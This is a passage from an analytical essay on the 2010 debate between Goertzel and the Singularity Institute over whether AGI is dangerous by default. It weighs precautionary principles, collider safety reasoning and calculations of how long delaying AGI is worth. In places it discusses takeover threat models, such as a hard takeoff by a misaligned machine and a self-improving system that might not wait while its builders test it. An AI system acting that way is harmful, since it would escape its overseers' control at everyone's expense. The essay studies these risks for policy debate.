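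Häggström then imagined an opponent who did the reverse. The opponent argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some definite obstacle, such as a theorem showing that no method of finding a design is better than blind search. Until somebody identifies that obstacle, the opponent assumes that superintelligence is within reach and dismisses every doubt as a mere logical possibility. Häggström thought this view was exactly as arbitrary as his colleagues'.

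People can do the same with the Scary Idea. A critic can assume that AGI will be safe until somebody proves that it would be lethal, and a believer can assume the reverse. Each can then correctly point out that the other has no proof.

Dubhashi asked Häggström whether he had to work out the probability of every crazy scenario, such as a black hole at the CERN particle collider destroying the world, before he could call something else more urgent. He had a point, since the police cannot investigate a million suspects. But Häggström answered that physicists had given strong arguments that the collider was safe, whereas people who dismissed the danger from AI had only a hunch. Once somebody has offered reasons for a hypothesis, those who reject it need reasons too, and neither side may treat its own view as proved just because the other has failed to prove the opposite. This does not mean that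 each hypothesis should start at 50 per cent, which was the lottery player's mistake.

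## Should a new technology be presumed dangerous until it is shown to be safe?

People who agree that the danger of AGI is unsettled must still decide whether anyone may build it in the meantime. Governments had faced the same question about pesticides, power stations and genetically modified crops long before 2010. Their best-known answer is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a danger before anyone has proved it exists. The rules differ in how much of the burden of proof they shift.

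### From Rio to Wingspread

Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This changes only the standard of proof. Someone who wants to restrict a pesticide still has to show that it poses a serious threat, but the manufacturer can't win just by pointing out that the science is incomplete.

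The Wingspread Statement, issued by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, went further. It dropped the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible, and it placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of on the public. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) remarks that everything then depends on what the proponent has to show, which the Statement leaves open. A company might have to show that its product is probably harmless, or that it could not possibly hurt anyone.

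Sunstein also borrows a list of versions of the precautionary principle from another lawyer, Richard Stewart. Two of them require supporters of an activity that might do substantial harm to show that it presents no appreciable risk, but they differ in what happens if the supporters can't. One prohibits the activity, while the other allows it with the best available safety technology. If Goertzel could not show that OpenCog was safe, the first version would have ended his project, and the second would have made him add safeguards.

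### More's alternative

Max More proposed the opposite rule in *The Proactionary Principle*. More led the Extropy Institute, an organisation of transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He based the rule largely on discussions at a summit the institute held in 2004. The keynote participants included Kurzweil, whom Goertzel later named as rejecting the Scary Idea. By 2010 Goertzel chaired another transhumanist group, Humanity+, and Vassar, the Singularity Institute's head, sat on its board. People on both sides of the dispute therefore belonged to the circles in which More had developed his rule.

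More reasoned that freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so the burden of proof belongs to those who want to restrict it. They should consider restrictions only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". They must also count what people would lose by giving up the technology, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. More's first draft was mainly about what people must do when somebody proposes a restriction. By July 2005, the revised *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) also mentioned responsibilities for those who develop and deploy technologies. But the burden of proof remained on those who wanted restrictions, including in the nearly final version that More (2005) sent to the Extropy mailing list that November.

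| Rule | Who has to argue | What they must show | What happens until they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Mainly those who want protection | A threat of serious or irreversible damage, without full certainty | Not stated |
| Wingspread Statement | The proponent of the activity | Not stated | People take precautions |
| Stewart's strictest version | Supporters of the activity | No appreciable risk | The activity stops |
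| Proactionary principle | Those who want restrictions | Significant probability and severity | Innovation continues |

According to More, the precautionary principle won arguments unfairly by making innovators look reckless before anyone had examined the evidence. He wrote that if people had applied it widely, they would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. X-rays support his case because they injured many of the people who first worked with them, and others learned from those injuries to use shielding. He wanted people to deal with most side effects this way, through repair and compensation, and he preferred the common law, which makes people pay for the harm they cause.

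None of this works for extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the mistake or sue the company responsible. More's rule partly allows for this, because under it people discount a harm according to how easily they could adapt to it. They could not adapt to extinction, so they should not discount it.

### Which side followed which rule?

Neither rule is named in Goertzel's argument or in the comments he quoted. In the *Ben Goertzel* thread, one participant recommended More's essay *The Perils of Precaution*, and another mentioned the precautionary principle while discussing climate change. But the commenters who told Goertzel to prove his machine safe or stop were applying something like Stewart's strictest version of the principle, and the one who demanded complete certainty went beyond it. Goertzel sounded like More in the post that IEET republished, where he wrote that responsible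 development did not mean "fixating on speculative possible dangers" and that theory and experiment should grow together.

More's proactionary principle supports Goertzel less than it seems to. It allows restrictions when a severe harm has a significant probability, which is a lower standard than "highly likely", and Goertzel had accepted that AGI carried significant risks. If a 5 per cent chance of extinction counts as significant, someone could follow the principle, reject the Scary Idea and still want to restrict AGI. They would then have to show that the restriction was proportionate and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

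The strong precautionary principle requires even less. Sunstein interprets it as requiring a minimum of scientific plausibility, since nobody thinks a warning from "someone, somewhere" is enough to justify regulation. Believers in the Scary Idea would therefore still have to argue their case, but only to show that the danger is plausible. Goertzel's hungry aliens would probably fail this test, but by his own admission AGI would pass it.

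The thread's discussion of climate change was about whether ignorance alone could justify precautions. The economist Martin Weitzman had shown that when people are unsure of their own probability estimates, extreme disasters can weigh so heavily that the expected cost can't be calculated. He concluded that people should spend more on preventing such disasters. The writer Jim Manzi called this an elaborate form of the precautionary principle, and objected that someone who knew nothing would then have to spend everything on the most unknown danger. The participant who described their exchange warned against using the same shortcut for AGI, because it would work equally well for killer vacuum cleaners.

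Another participant asked whether anyone at the Institute had argued this way. This person understood the Institute to be claiming that it had good reasons for thinking Friendliness was hard. If so, precaution could lower the standard those reasons had to meet, but the Institute would still have to give them.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein mainly objects that the strong principle, taken literally, forbids everything, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator that approves drugs slowly protects patients from bad medicines but also delays their access to good ones. Sunstein argues that people overlook such risks because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and tend to think of nature as kind.

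Such mistakes can be deadly. Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, repeats an example from a later book by Sunstein. In 2002 Zambia refused thousands of tons of American corn because it probably contained some genetically modified kernels. The World Health Organization's "conservative scenario" was that at least 35,000 Zambians would starve if the country could not find more corn.

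Goertzel made a similar argument about AGI. He suspected that people could not manage their increasingly dangerous technologies without help, and that advanced AGI was their best hope of surviving the century. If he was right, going without AGI might also lead to extinction, and a strong precautionary principle would forbid both building it and not building it. A participant in the thread imagined civilisations so cautious, and so slow to develop, that a natural disaster destroyed them before they had the technology to survive it.

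### Precaution for catastrophes only

Ahteensuu thinks Sunstein's objection defeats only implausible versions of the principle. Under the Wingspread Statement, people must examine the alternatives to an activity, including no action. Ahteensuu would also apply the principle to the precautions themselves, ruling out any that plausibly created an unacceptable risk.

He rejects a complete reversal of the burden of proof. Nobody can show that an activity has no harmful consequences, because nobody can test for dangers that nobody has thought of. Its supporters can at most show that it does not have the harmful effects identified in a risk assessment. This is a sensible standard for the 2010 dispute. Goertzel would not have had to be completely certain, but he would have had to answer the specific dangers that the Institute had described, such as a hard takeoff by a machine with slightly the wrong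 goals.

Other philosophers avoid the paralysis Sunstein describes by reserving the precautionary principle for catastrophes. Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when they lack reliable probabilities, face a realistic prospect of an unacceptable outcome, and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.

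AGI in 2010 arguably met the first two conditions, though people disagreed about how realistic the prospect was. The last condition is harder to meet. Goertzel hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing", and many of the Institute's supporters also wanted enormous benefits from AGI, so they could hardly say they cared little about the gains. They could say that waiting would only postpone most of the gains, as long as somebody could eventually build a safe AGI. But Goertzel doubted that anybody could prove an AGI safe, and people who died during the wait would get nothing.

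Daniel Steel, another philosopher, added a consistency test, under which a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. If a plausible threat of extinction is enough to stop AGI, a plausible threat of extinction from stopping AGI is enough to block the ban. Goertzel's suspicion about surviving the century might therefore defeat a ban, but only if it was about as well supported as the danger from AGI. He gave hardly any argument for it, although he had criticized the Institute for the same failing.

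A different reason for treating AGI as special is that its builders would be risking other people's lives. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, discuss an example from the philosophers Anton Petrenko and Dan McArthur. A man may play Russian roulette on himself if he thinks it worthwhile, but not on someone else without their consent, even if the chance of the gun firing is one in many millions. The example is persuasive because the game is pointless. By contrast, hardly anyone wants to ban flying, even though airlines impose a tiny risk of death on people on the ground who never agreed to it. Lack of consent is a good reason to demand a strong case from AGI builders, but it doesn't make every risk, however small, unacceptable.

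### What physicists had to show

Kruel compared the Institute to a few very intelligent people who say that a particle collider could destroy the world, while all the experts working on it say there is no risk. He meant that the people giving the warning should have to prove the danger. But the physicists who ran the colliders had not simply dismissed the warnings.

In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Letters in Scientific American led to public worry that it might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. They gave theoretical reasons why a disaster could not happen, and pointed out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying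 it. A second group used the rarity of stellar explosions to calculate that the chance of a strangelet disaster was less than 2 in 100 million. RHIC began colliding particles in 2000.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published safety studies in 2003 and 2008 before starting the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). These also relied heavily on cosmic rays, some of which collide with far more energy than anything in the LHC. A serious objection was that a tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. Physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, and these stars have survived.

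The laboratories accepted that they had to argue for the machines' safety once somebody had described a specific danger. But nobody had set a standard of proof beforehand, and construction continued while the physicists wrote their reports, so the machines were in effect presumed safe. The courts put the burden of proof on the critics. In August 2010, two months before Goertzel's post, an American appeals court rejected a lawsuit against the LHC because a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue.

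Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought that some of his colleagues had been satisfied too easily. A risk of 2 in 100 million sounds negligible, but with 6 billion people in the world it allows for as many as

(2 × 10⁻⁸) × (6 × 10⁹) = 120

expected deaths. The Brookhaven group's most cautious limit from astronomical evidence allowed for 60,000. Kent accepted that this group relied mainly on theory and not on that limit. But he calculated that to be consistent with the rules on radiation, the risk of catastrophe should be no more than about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

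AGI projects could not have shown that their risk was anywhere near that low. They also could not have used the physicists' best argument, because self-improving computer programs have not been running in nature for billions of years. So although Kruel's comparison supports his request that the Institute describe a definite danger and explain why it was likely, it also supports asking Goertzel for a safety argument before he ran a machine that might be capable of a hard takeoff.

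In *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008), Yudkowsky asked whether society should ban risky physics. One commenter thought two of the dangers were very improbable, and bet that an argument nobody had yet spelled out thoroughly could rule them out completely. The commenter may well have been right, but Goertzel complained about this kind of confidence in believers in the Scary Idea.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

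A safety report can be mistaken, just as a proof can. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used the LHC to show how much this matters. Let *C* be a catastrophe, and *S* the possibility that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(*C*) = P(*C* | *S*) × P(*S*) + P(*C* | not *S*) × P(not *S*)

The report gives only P(*C* | *S*), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The argument could be unsound because its theory is false, its model leaves something out, or its calculations contain an error. In 1954, for example, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one kind of lithium.

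Suppose a report estimates a one in a billion chance that a collider will destroy the Earth. A commenter on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a blog post about the work of Ord and his colleagues, understood them to be saying that the case for the LHC's safety had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when that case is wrong, the total chance is about 1 in 10 million, or 100 times the report's estimate.

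The same commenter noticed that a flaw in the reasoning would mean that nobody had proved the LHC safe, but not that the LHC was dangerous. The 1 in 1,000 has to come from a prior, which the formula cannot supply. If a person thinks the disaster would be a one-in-a-billion event even without the safety argument, a mistake in the argument doesn't change that estimate.

It applies just as well to arguments that something is dangerous. The figures below are invented, except for the 1 in 10,000 chance of error in the first row.

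| Conclusion of the argument | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Risk if it is unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collider is safe | 1 in a billion | 99.99% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| An AGI is safe | 1 in a million | 90% | 5% | About 0.5% |
| An AGI is deadly | 90% | 60% | 5% | 56% |
| An AGI is deadly | 90% | 20% | 5% | 22% |

Doubt about an argument moves the total towards what a person would have believed without it. For someone who starts at 5 per cent, even a very good argument for safety leaves a risk thousands of times greater than the argument's own figure. Doubt also weakens an argument for danger. To reach a total of 80 per cent, this person would have to be about 88 per cent sure that the argument in the last two rows was sound. Nobody could reasonably be that sure of an argument whose premises they had never seen set out.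 But someone who gave it only a one-in-five chance of being sound would still face a 22 per cent risk of extinction, which is enough to worry anyone who rejects the Scary Idea.

### Hanson's reply to Goertzel

Hanson replied to Goertzel in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He still doubted that an unnoticed machine in a basement would take over the world within a month. Even if one could, he thought its creators were very unlikely to constrain it with a provably friendly design, and even less likely to do so with a design that came from a small team working in secret.

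He was less reassuring about the long run. He expected the economy to speed up suddenly and most future intelligence to be in machines. He also thought it inevitable that uncontrolled competition would produce creatures with different values from ours and behavior we dislike. In that sense he considered "a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI" likely. But he saw little point in trying to prevent it any time soon. He thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors', and he thought trying to set up a world government to stop this would be riskier overall.

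Hanson's post compares the danger with the danger of the remedy, as Sunstein recommends. Goertzel could infer little from Hanson's rejection of the Scary Idea, because Hanson rejected it while expecting machines that the Institute would have called unfriendly. But Hanson's comparison is incomplete. He didn't estimate how bad a world government would be, and there are many options between a world government and doing nothing. Countries license drugs and inspect each other's nuclear sites without a world government. Someone who says that every attempt at coordination would be worse than the danger also has to argue for that claim.

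### A recent call for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

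This is close to Stewart's strictest version of precaution, but applied to a single technology. Builders would have to stop until they had met the standard, and critics would not have to show that extinction was likely. The Statement also answers Goertzel's old question of who would decide whether a safety argument was good enough. Scientists and the public would both have to agree, and requiring the public's agreement addresses at least part of the worry about consent. The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, and a determined minority might be able to keep the ban in place forever.

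## How likely must extinction be before it justifies holding back?

A long ban on AGI might save everybody, but in the meantime people would go on dying of diseases that AGI could have cured. Goertzel made this point in the post that IEET republished, replying to the commenter who had compared building an unproven AGI to committing the Holocaust. He wrote that anyone who avoids creating a beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma", since advanced AGI would surely help people cure diseases and live much longer.

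He was half joking, but in their slogans both he and the other side treated possible outcomes as certain, the commenter with deaths and Goertzel with cures. To compare the two losses, people need to know how likely each one is and how much a delay would change it.

### The costs of the two mistakes

Decision theorists set a standard of proof by asking what each possible mistake would cost. A jury can convict an innocent person, at a cost of *I*, or acquit a guilty one, at a cost of *G*. If *p* is the probability of guilt, convicting is the better choice when

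*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *I*, or *p* > *I* / (*I* + *G*)

The eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is therefore ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything over 50 per cent is enough. People have to agree on how bad each mistake is before they can agree on the standard, and according to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, legal scholars still disagree about this after more than half a century of work.

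*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) gives the example of a man who arrives to clean the gutters with a ladder that is too short. He needs good evidence that the householder's ladder is safe before he climbs it, but he can stay on the ground without any evidence that it is unsafe, because he values his life more than clean gutters. He can remain undecided about whether the ladder is safe. If he only wanted to know the truth about it, he would have no reason to demand stronger evidence for one answer than for the other.

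Extinction would be so bad that the commenters could be justified in demanding that Goertzel wait. But its severity isn't evidence for the Scary Idea, the claim that advanced AGI is dangerous by default, so it doesn't provide the argument he demanded.

Whether it justified their demand depends on how harmful it would be not to climb. If the house is on fire and the ladder is the only way out, the same man should climb unless he has strong evidence that it will break. Goertzel thought humanity's situation was closer to the burning house. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) describes a similar trade-off in law, where an easily met standard for liability deters harmful acts but also discourages useful ones.

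### A year of waiting

Let *r* be the amount by which a delay reduces the probability of extinction, *L* the loss if extinction happens, and *C* the cost of the delay. The delay is worth having when

*r* × *L* > *C*, or *r* > *C* / *L*

A reader in the *Ben Goertzel* thread imagined a project that ran millions of sped-up computer copies of Yudkowsky. Somebody asked why the copies should not design a provably safe AI before making themselves more intelligent. The reader answered that 150,000 people die every day, which gives a figure for *C*, and that less benign copies of other people might be competing with the Yudkowsky copies.

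If AGI would end all these deaths, a year's delay would result in 150,000 × 365, or about 55 million, deaths. Extinction in 2010 would have killed about 7 billion people. A year's delay would therefore break even if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points (55 million ÷ 7 billion).

This threshold applies to *r*, not to the probability of extinction itself. Someone who puts that probability at only 5 per cent but expects a year of research to lower it to 3 per cent has a good reason to wait.

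The overall risk still matters, because the people who die during the delay would have benefited from AGI only if it had turned out well. Let *p* be the probability of extinction if the builders go ahead now, and *d* the fraction of people who die in a year. Waiting saves more of the people now alive if

*r* > (1 − *p*) × *d* / (1 − *d*)

| Risk if the builders go ahead now | Reduction needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk that the year must remove |
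|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 percentage points | 15% |
| 20% | 0.63 percentage points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.39 percentage points | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.08 percentage points | 0.09% |

Someone who believes the Scary Idea can therefore justify waiting even if it brings hardly any progress in safety. But if the risk of extinction is put at one in twenty, waiting is justified only if researchers can remove about a seventh of that risk in a year.

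Such a person also can't wait very long. Even if a delay removed the whole risk, a 5 per cent risk would justify waiting no more than about six and a half years, and a 1 per cent risk no more than about 15 months, because a longer delay would cause more deaths than it could prevent. Nobody at the Institute could promise a proof of Friendliness by any particular date, so on these assumptions a moderate risk would have been a poor reason to make Goertzel wait for one.

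But the assumptions are very favourable to Goertzel. He had said that AGI would help to cure diseases, not that it would prevent every death. If it prevented only half of all deaths, half as many people would die because of a given delay, and the longest justifiable delay would roughly double. He gave no argument for the size of the benefit, and he needed one as much as the Institute's supporters needed one for hard takeoff.

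The number of deaths also depends on what everyone else does. If OpenCog had a one in a hundred chance of producing the first AGI, and other projects were equally careful, stopping it would avert about a hundredth of the danger and delay about a hundredth of the benefit. The balance between danger and benefit would stay the same, but Goertzel would be responsible for far less than either slogan implies.

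Bostrom, whom Goertzel had named as someone who rejected the Scary Idea, later published much more detailed calculations of this kind. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, and puts current deaths at 170,000 a day. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it immediately therefore gives people a longer life expectancy than never building it if the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies

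(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97 per cent

On these figures, the Scary Idea could be true and building AGI would still be better for living people than giving it up for ever. This matters to the 2010 dispute because, if nobody could supply the proof, as Goertzel suspected, demanding it would have meant giving up AGI for ever. However, the result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall from 97 to 33 per cent.

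Life expectancy is also a questionable measure of what people want. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. People could also delay building AGI while safety improves. When he includes this option, he finds that the best delay is usually between zero and a few years, though it is longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

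### People who do not exist yet

So far *L* has included only the people alive today. Including everyone who might live later changes the answer enormously. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, could support 10²³ people at a time, with about 10¹³ stars and 10¹⁰ people around each. By his estimate, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

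This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed, and a far stronger one than Goertzel's grandmother. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes only about a billionth of what humanity could have, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, then reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of

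0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years

A one-year delay therefore breaks even if it reduces the risk of extinction by about one in a billion, a threshold some eight million times lower than when only living people count. With a threshold this low, it hardly matters whether extinction is likely or merely possible, because almost any delay that makes humanity safer overall would be worth it.

But people have to show that a delay does make humanity safer overall. It might let a more careless project finish first, or leave people exposed for longer to nuclear war and engineered diseases that a good AGI could have prevented. Let *b* be the yearly chance of extinction from causes that a successful AGI would remove. Ignoring the tiny cost of settling the galaxies a year late, waiting is then worthwhile if

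*r* > (1 − *p*) × *b* / (1 − *b*)

This is the earlier formula with other extinction risks in place of ordinary deaths. If *b* is one in a thousand and the risk from AGI is 5 per cent, a year's delay has to reduce the risk from AGI by about a tenth of a percentage point. That threshold is far below 0.75 points but nearly a million times higher than one in a billion. Anyone who counts future generations and wants to stop AGI research still has to estimate the other extinction risks, which Goertzel thought were serious.

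People disagree about whether those who may never be born should count. One participant in the 2010 discussion treated extinction as an infinite loss because it would prevent all future people from existing, and treated the loss of the grandmothers as finite. Another counted only the 6.8 billion people then alive. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a person who cares mainly about existing people must weigh their risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. His 2026 paper takes that person's point of view and leaves future generations for later work. He could therefore defend delays of millions of years in the 2003 paper and of a few years in the 2026 paper without contradicting himself.

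### When nobody knows the odds

Some people hope to avoid estimating the probabilities by arguing that ignorance is itself a reason for caution. The most sophisticated version of this argument is Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which came up in the thread in connection with climate change.

The expected loss from disasters depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get worse. Suppose each step up a scale of disasters is ten times as bad as the one before. If each step is also a hundred times rarer, the worst disasters add very little to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each step is only ten times rarer, every step adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say a probability distribution has a "fat tail" when the chances of extreme events shrink this slowly.

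Uncertainty about which model is right tends to make extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose a climate model predicts 3°C of warming, with errors that follow a bell curve and a standard deviation of 1.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is then about 1 in 650,000. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the standard deviation should be 5°C. The chance of more than 10°C rises to about 1 in 125, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the original standard deviation is too small.

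*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) presents a model in which the value of a little more consumption after a catastrophe becomes infinite, so people today should be willing to give up almost anything to provide it. Weitzman argued that learning from experience can't solve this problem, because experience teaches people too little about events far outside it. To get a usable answer, he had to limit the loss by putting a price on the survival of civilization, much as economists put a price on preventing one death. He admitted that the results then depended critically on this price, which he presumed to be very large.

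Other economists thought his theorem had implausible implications. Nordhaus (2010) argued that it holds only under limited conditions. According to Econlib, Nordhaus also calculated that the theorem implies the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. That values the world at 10²⁴ dollars, about 15 billion times what it produced in 2010.

Manzi complained that such reasoning turns ignorance into a reason for unlimited spending. In a passage that The New Republic quoted, he warned that eliminating every theorized risk from climate change, genetic technology or asteroids would sacrifice so much economic and technological development that it would "cripple our ability" to deal with other dangers. Goertzel had the same worry about giving up AGI. Manzi also saw no good reason to assume any particular shape for the probability distribution. Marginal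 Revolution's *Critique of Marty Weitzman on uncertainty* (2008) answered that people still have to act as if they had some estimate, and do so all the time in their own lives.

In the *Ben Goertzel* thread, a participant called all the talk about uncertainty a "red herring" and argued that Weitzman's result came from imaginary people who regard death as infinitely bad. The participant said that if you add up the welfare of all future generations, even a small chance of extinction outweighs large sacrifices today, however confident you are about the odds, but that people willing to make only limited sacrifices for those generations can reject this conclusion. The participant added that money spent on one existential risk can't be spent on the others, so even a vast *L* doesn't show which risk to tackle first.

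The reader was right, at least about extinction. A population of 7 billion can't lose more than 7 billion lives, so if only living people count, the loss can't be infinite, however fat the tail. Suppose somebody thinks the risk from AGI is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent. The expected number of deaths is 350 million, the same as if they were sure the risk was 5 per cent. Their ignorance gives them no extra reason to halt AGI research. It may give them a reason to run tests, if they can learn from the tests which figure is correct.

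### Is 1 per cent a small probability?

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In 1999 the philosopher Neil Manson compared this wager to the argument that the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies banning whatever might cause it. Both are open to the same objection, because there might be a god who punishes believers, and a ban might also lead to a catastrophe. If any possibility is enough, people have as much reason to reject the ban as to adopt it.

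Yudkowsky described a version without infinities in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if the victim refuses. However improbable the victim finds this, the stranger can always name a bigger number. A victim who decides by multiplying probabilities by stakes may hand over the money. Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay, and regarded the case as an unsolved problem for this way of making decisions. Several years later, one critic in the *Ben Goertzel* thread asked whether people should still care about the Scary Idea if its probability was one divided by a number of that size.

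Another reader denied that the example in which extinction had a 1 per cent chance and meant a loss of a million units was a mugging. The reader argued that anyone who includes one absurdly improbable outcome in a calculation has to include all the others that are equally improbable, which nobody can do. But events with a probability of 1 per cent happen quite often, and people sensibly plan for them. The reader did criticize the example for assuming that everything would be fine in the other 99 per cent of cases, because those probably included other outcomes about as likely as extinction that had to be counted separately.

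Others disputed the numbers. One critic thought the 1 per cent probability was 100 to 1,000 times too high. Someone else replied that the loss of a million units was 1,000 to 10,000 times too low. With both corrections, the expected loss is between 1 and 100 times the example's original figure, so a person who accepted the critic's much lower probability could have even more reason to worry.

Whether 1 per cent is small therefore depends on whose lives count. If only people now alive count, a 1 per cent risk amounts to 70 million expected deaths, slightly more than the number of people who would die during a year's delay. A risk of one in 100,000 amounts to 70,000 expected deaths, fewer than occur in half a day, and would not justify a long delay even if waiting removed it completely. If all future generations count too, both risks are enormous.

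The critic also objected that believing the Scary Idea might make the disaster more likely, because a careless researcher may overtake a cautious one. This is a better objection than the one about the size of the probability. It doesn't apply to Pascal's argument, since he could assume that believing in God would not make damnation more likely.

### From likely to possible

The Institute's supporters often moved from saying that extinction was likely to saying that it was possible and would be terrible. In *Tom Friedman Has a Standing Invitation to My Weekly Poker Game*, Manzi (2009) had noticed climate campaigners doing the same. Faced with the scientific consensus, he wrote, they went from "we must do this or die" to "it's possible that we might die", and then to some version of Pascal's wager.

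People can honestly switch to a better argument, but they should admit that they have switched. The Scary Idea is a claim about what will probably happen, while the new claim is that people should act differently because of what might happen. Evidence about hard takeoff could be enough to establish the first claim without settling the second, which also depends on how much a delay would help and what would be lost by it.

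The new claim also helps supporters of a halt less than it appears to. If extinction is 90 per cent likely, a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it reduces the risk by 0.08 percentage points. If extinction is only 5 per cent likely, the delay has to reduce the risk by more than nine times as much, although there is much less risk to remove. Supporters who fall back on the lower probability therefore need either much better evidence that delay reduces the risk or an argument for counting future generations.

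Safety research is much easier to defend than a halt, because it doesn't require anyone to stop working on AGI. Suppose $25 million of it, the amount Goertzel wanted for his AGI toddler, reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million. That would save 7,000 lives on average, at about $3,600 each, which is very cheap. If the risk of extinction were 5 per cent, a year's halt would have to reduce it by roughly 7,500 times as much to break even.

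One participant in the *Ben Goertzel* thread drew this distinction without the arithmetic. A supporter of the Institute had pointed out that many people were working on AI and nobody on a formal theory of human preferences. The participant tentatively agreed that it would be good to have such a theory ready in time, but thought campaigning against all AI research would be less useful and less likely to succeed. They expected it to take a long time to build even a computer that could do what a mouse can do, considered that research harmless, and saw no need yet to shut down anyone's work. A halt would also be hard to keep up. Marginal Revolution observed in 2008 that voters dislike paying every year to prevent an unlikely disaster when all they get in return is that nothing happens.

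Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the machine itself. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before putting the machine to general use. He also models a series of safety tests, with the builders deploying the machine sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. He warns that a badly organized pause could do more harm than good.

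Häggström, the mathematician who had criticized his colleagues for putting the whole burden of proof on the other side, called the paper's support for speed "abhorrent". In Bostrom's models, older people have the most to gain from an early launch, but Häggström, who was 58, thought the race to build superintelligence threatened his chances of reaching 65.

If applied in 2010, Bostrom's plan would have let Goertzel keep working on OpenCog and stop when it was nearly finished. That would satisfy someone who expects gradual progress, as Goertzel did. Someone who expects a hard takeoff would reply that the builders might not recognize when to stop, and that a machine able to improve itself might not wait while they tested it.

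## Was the argument Goertzel asked for ever supplied?

In his early 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel promised to stop his work if anyone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably destroy humanity. Nobody had done so in the more than sixteen months since his post on the Scary Idea. Michael Anissimov, a long-time member of the Institute's staff, had told him after the post that he would write a systematic, rigorous argument, but had not delivered it.

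Some of the people who attacked OpenCog online seem to have thought that the argument already existed. Goertzel recalled people commenting that the Institute had proved OpenCog would kill everyone if it reached human level. By Goertzel's account, Anissimov meant to show that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness was "almost certain to kill all humans". That was more than he needed to show, because the careful form of the Scary Idea claims only that extinction is highly likely.

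### The standard Goertzel set

Yudkowsky had told Goertzel several times that a clear rational argument need not be mathematical. Goertzel agreed, and wanted something like *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers argued that people will build human-level AI, which will lead to AI smarter than any human. That will lead to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He defended each step separately and answered objections to it.

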